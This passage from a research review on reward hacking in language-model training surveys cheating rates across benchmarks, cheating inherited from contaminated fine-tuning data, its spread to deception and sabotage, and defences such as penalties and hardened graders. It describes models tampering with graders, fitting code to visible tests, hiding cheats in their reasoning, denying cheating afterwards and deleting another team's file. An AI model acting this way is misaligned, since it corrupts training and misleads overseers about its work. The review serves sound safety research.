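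Repairing the checker has had mixed results. *TinyV* uses a small model to recheck every answer that the rule-based checker rejects, so it can recover right answers but cannot catch wrong ones that the rules accept. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Researchers also retrained the judge that had accepted empty answers, using the kinds of text that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses in their tests, but a new search still found text that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

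Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to decide when to stop training, which preserves the early gains but does not extend them. In another study from the review, labels for 20% of the problems kept training on majority-vote answers from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models kept producing whatever the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

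## Models that pass the checks without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In programming it takes two main forms. A model can fit its answer to the tests it can see, so the program works on those inputs and few others. It can also interfere with the grading, so the result no longer depends on whether the program works. Hidden tests catch most programs fitted to the visible tests, but preventing interference requires a grader that the model cannot alter.

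A program written to suit the visible tests can be hard to tell from an honest mistake, because both may pass those tests and fail the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a program with this pattern of results as cheating only if its code shows that it was written to suit the visible tests.

### How often models cheat in 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

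| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition that includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which is bad behaviour but not quite the same as passing a test with a broken program.

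Cheating rates differ across other tests and tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on another set of cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed honestly. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, so the measured rate depends heavily on how closely auditors examine the runs.

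All of these figures describe finished models. They don't show how often a model cheats during training, when cheating can change its parameters.

### Weak tests in training environments

Rajan's audit measures the opportunity to cheat. In the tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote passing patches that behaved differently from the reference on more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Cheating is still possible on newer, better benchmarks. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 still managed to cheat on 23 of 100 sampled tasks when asked to.

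Models that have not been asked to cheat exploit these gaps much less. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch only if it behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement and was judged wrong in all three model reviews. A separate audit with a different standard of proof rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. A wrong patch can be an honest mistake, so neither figure measures how often models cheat.

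Wrong patches also get into training data. Besides the 6.9% in the public training set mentioned earlier, Rajan found that 5.4% of patches were wrong in a second set and 2.3% in a third. All the wrong patches had passed their tests.

### Inherited cheating

Much smaller amounts can matter if the examples show deliberate cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model has to reach a target number using each of the given numbers once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model submits its answer as code, and a test determines the reward. The model can tamper with the test, but the researchers can always check the answer against the original numbers. They count an answer as cheating if it passes the test but fails this second check.

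Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning with the test result as the reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had collected about 16,000 and, as is standard practice, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution, and 1.2% of the solutions that passed were cheats. The six models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but cheating emerged during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi count two of the six as cheating, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both began within 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90% of their answers, while their honest success rate collapsed. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B cheated in less than 20% of their answers throughout, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

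Llama 3.2 3B resisted cheating when 1.2% of its training examples were cheats, but not when the proportion was higher. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. The model ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every level, and it reached that rate sooner at the higher levels.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on o4-mini's solutions, nearly always cheated by interfering with the grading. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the problem instead.

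### From one kind of cheating to wider misbehaviour

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and had another model check the passing programs for answers fitted to those tests. The share of cheats rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. These models had interfered with the grading or the problem in the number game but fitted answers to the tests on HumanEval, so they had learned something more general than one trick. The exact percentages are uncertain because the detector agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

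In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that Claude models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. As Khalifa and colleagues summarise it, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety work. According to Faisal, Anthropic research published in August 2026 again found that cheating in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

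Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced the first half of the 2025 result. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) adapted its set-up to four open-weight models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained the models on documents about how testing software works, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with a grader the models could tamper with. All four learned to cheat. In their written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B hid or disguised nearly all of their cheats, and the two Qwen models did so for about 30%, although training did not reward concealment.

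The spread to sabotage and deception has less independent support. Khalifa and colleagues did not test for this spread, and they say that whether contaminated training data could cause it is an open question.

Cheating can also spread by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without seeing anyone else do it. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no examples in view, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

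This matters for any pipeline that prompts a model with its own earlier work, as Absolute Zero does when it proposes tasks. A cheat that passes the checks could shape later outputs even before the model trains on it.

### How well the defences work

In the number game, Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing every example of cheating from the training data before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of problems honestly. The filter needs to run only once, but it requires knowing which answers are right.

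They also tried three remedies during reinforcement learning. All of them brought cheating below 20%, at very different costs:

- Forbidding interference in the prompt worked quickly but damaged the model. With the stricter wording its honest success fell to zero, and with the milder wording it settled near 40%.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards. It nearly eliminated cheating at test time, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.
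- A penalty for detected cheating let honest performance keep improving. It also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

Under GRPO, the penalty doesn't discourage cheating when a group of answers contains cheats and failures but no honest success. An honest success earns 1, a cheat earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0, with p no higher than 0.75 in these experiments. At p = 0.75, a group with one honest success, one cheat and two failures gets rewards of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. The cheat is below the average of 0.31, so training discourages it. If the group has one cheat and three failures, the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the cheat gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would without a penalty. On problems that the model can't yet solve, only a penalty that removes the whole reward takes away the incentive to cheat.

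Prohibitions also failed to eliminate cheating in other studies. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Hu and colleagues found that prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating during training but did not prevent it.

A learned reward may help where the test can't be trusted. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same number game and added a reward for resembling demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained on the true reward and rarely cheated, while a model trained on the test alone soon exploited it.

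Hardening the grader removes opportunities to pass without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which it cut agents' exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their success on the tasks. In another study, cited by Rajan, it lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate at deliberately attacking a benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%. Both studies tested finished models. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

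Repairing weak tests is harder than it first appeared. The first version of Rajan's audit reported that an automated procedure had repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that figure. Rajan has since corrected it. Three of the 11 tasks had not been hackable, and running the new tests confirmed repairs on only 2 of the other 8. The later repairs, most of which succeeded, involved running every test on both the wrong patch and a trusted solution.

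Model-based detectors are still weak. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests them on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contain a cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score is F1, which combines missed cheats and false alarms, averaged over the cheating and honest classes. Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set. Detection improved when more of the sessions in a comparison were honest, so it may fail when cheating has become common.

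Signals from inside the model look more promising in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tracked cheating, and they reduced the reward for answers that showed it. The share of Phi-4-mini's answers that were cheats fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

### When the policy also writes the checks

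Most of the defences that worked rely on something the model being trained did not produce. The data filter used the original numbers, and the repair procedure used a trusted solution. Self-play SWE-RL restores a project's original test files before grading, which is possible only because people wrote those files. When a model invents both the task and its tests, there are no human-written tests to restore.

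Hiding the tests also helps much less when the policy writes them, or shares its parameters with the model that does, because it can produce answers that pass them without seeing them. A simple file comparison can reveal that a model has altered someone else's test, but a lenient test that the model was asked to write looks like ordinary work.

A self-training pipeline can also recreate the conditions for inherited cheating. AutoIF fine-tunes a model on answers that passed the model's own checks, then trains it further against the same checks. Khalifa and colleagues used the same sequence with data that had passed an unreliable test. But AutoIF's policy writes plain text, and its checking functions stay fixed during the online rounds, so it has little chance to interfere with the grading. The greater risk is that it writes answers that satisfy a narrow checking function, such as short replies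 that ignore the question. None of the cheating experiments asked a policy to write its own checks, so it is still unmeasured how much worse the problem becomes when a policy does.

### Models that cheat little

More capable models do not always cheat more. Hu and colleagues gave models ten passing programs from an agent that had learned to cheat, then asked them to solve new problems. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheating in 84.9% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4%. Most open-weight models also stayed near zero, though some may have been unable to copy the cheating.

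A model's resistance to cheating is also not fixed. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated in the number game, even after training on o4-mini's cheats. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, it learned to cheat after it was trained on text about testing software and then on harder problems, and it concealed nearly all of its cheating.
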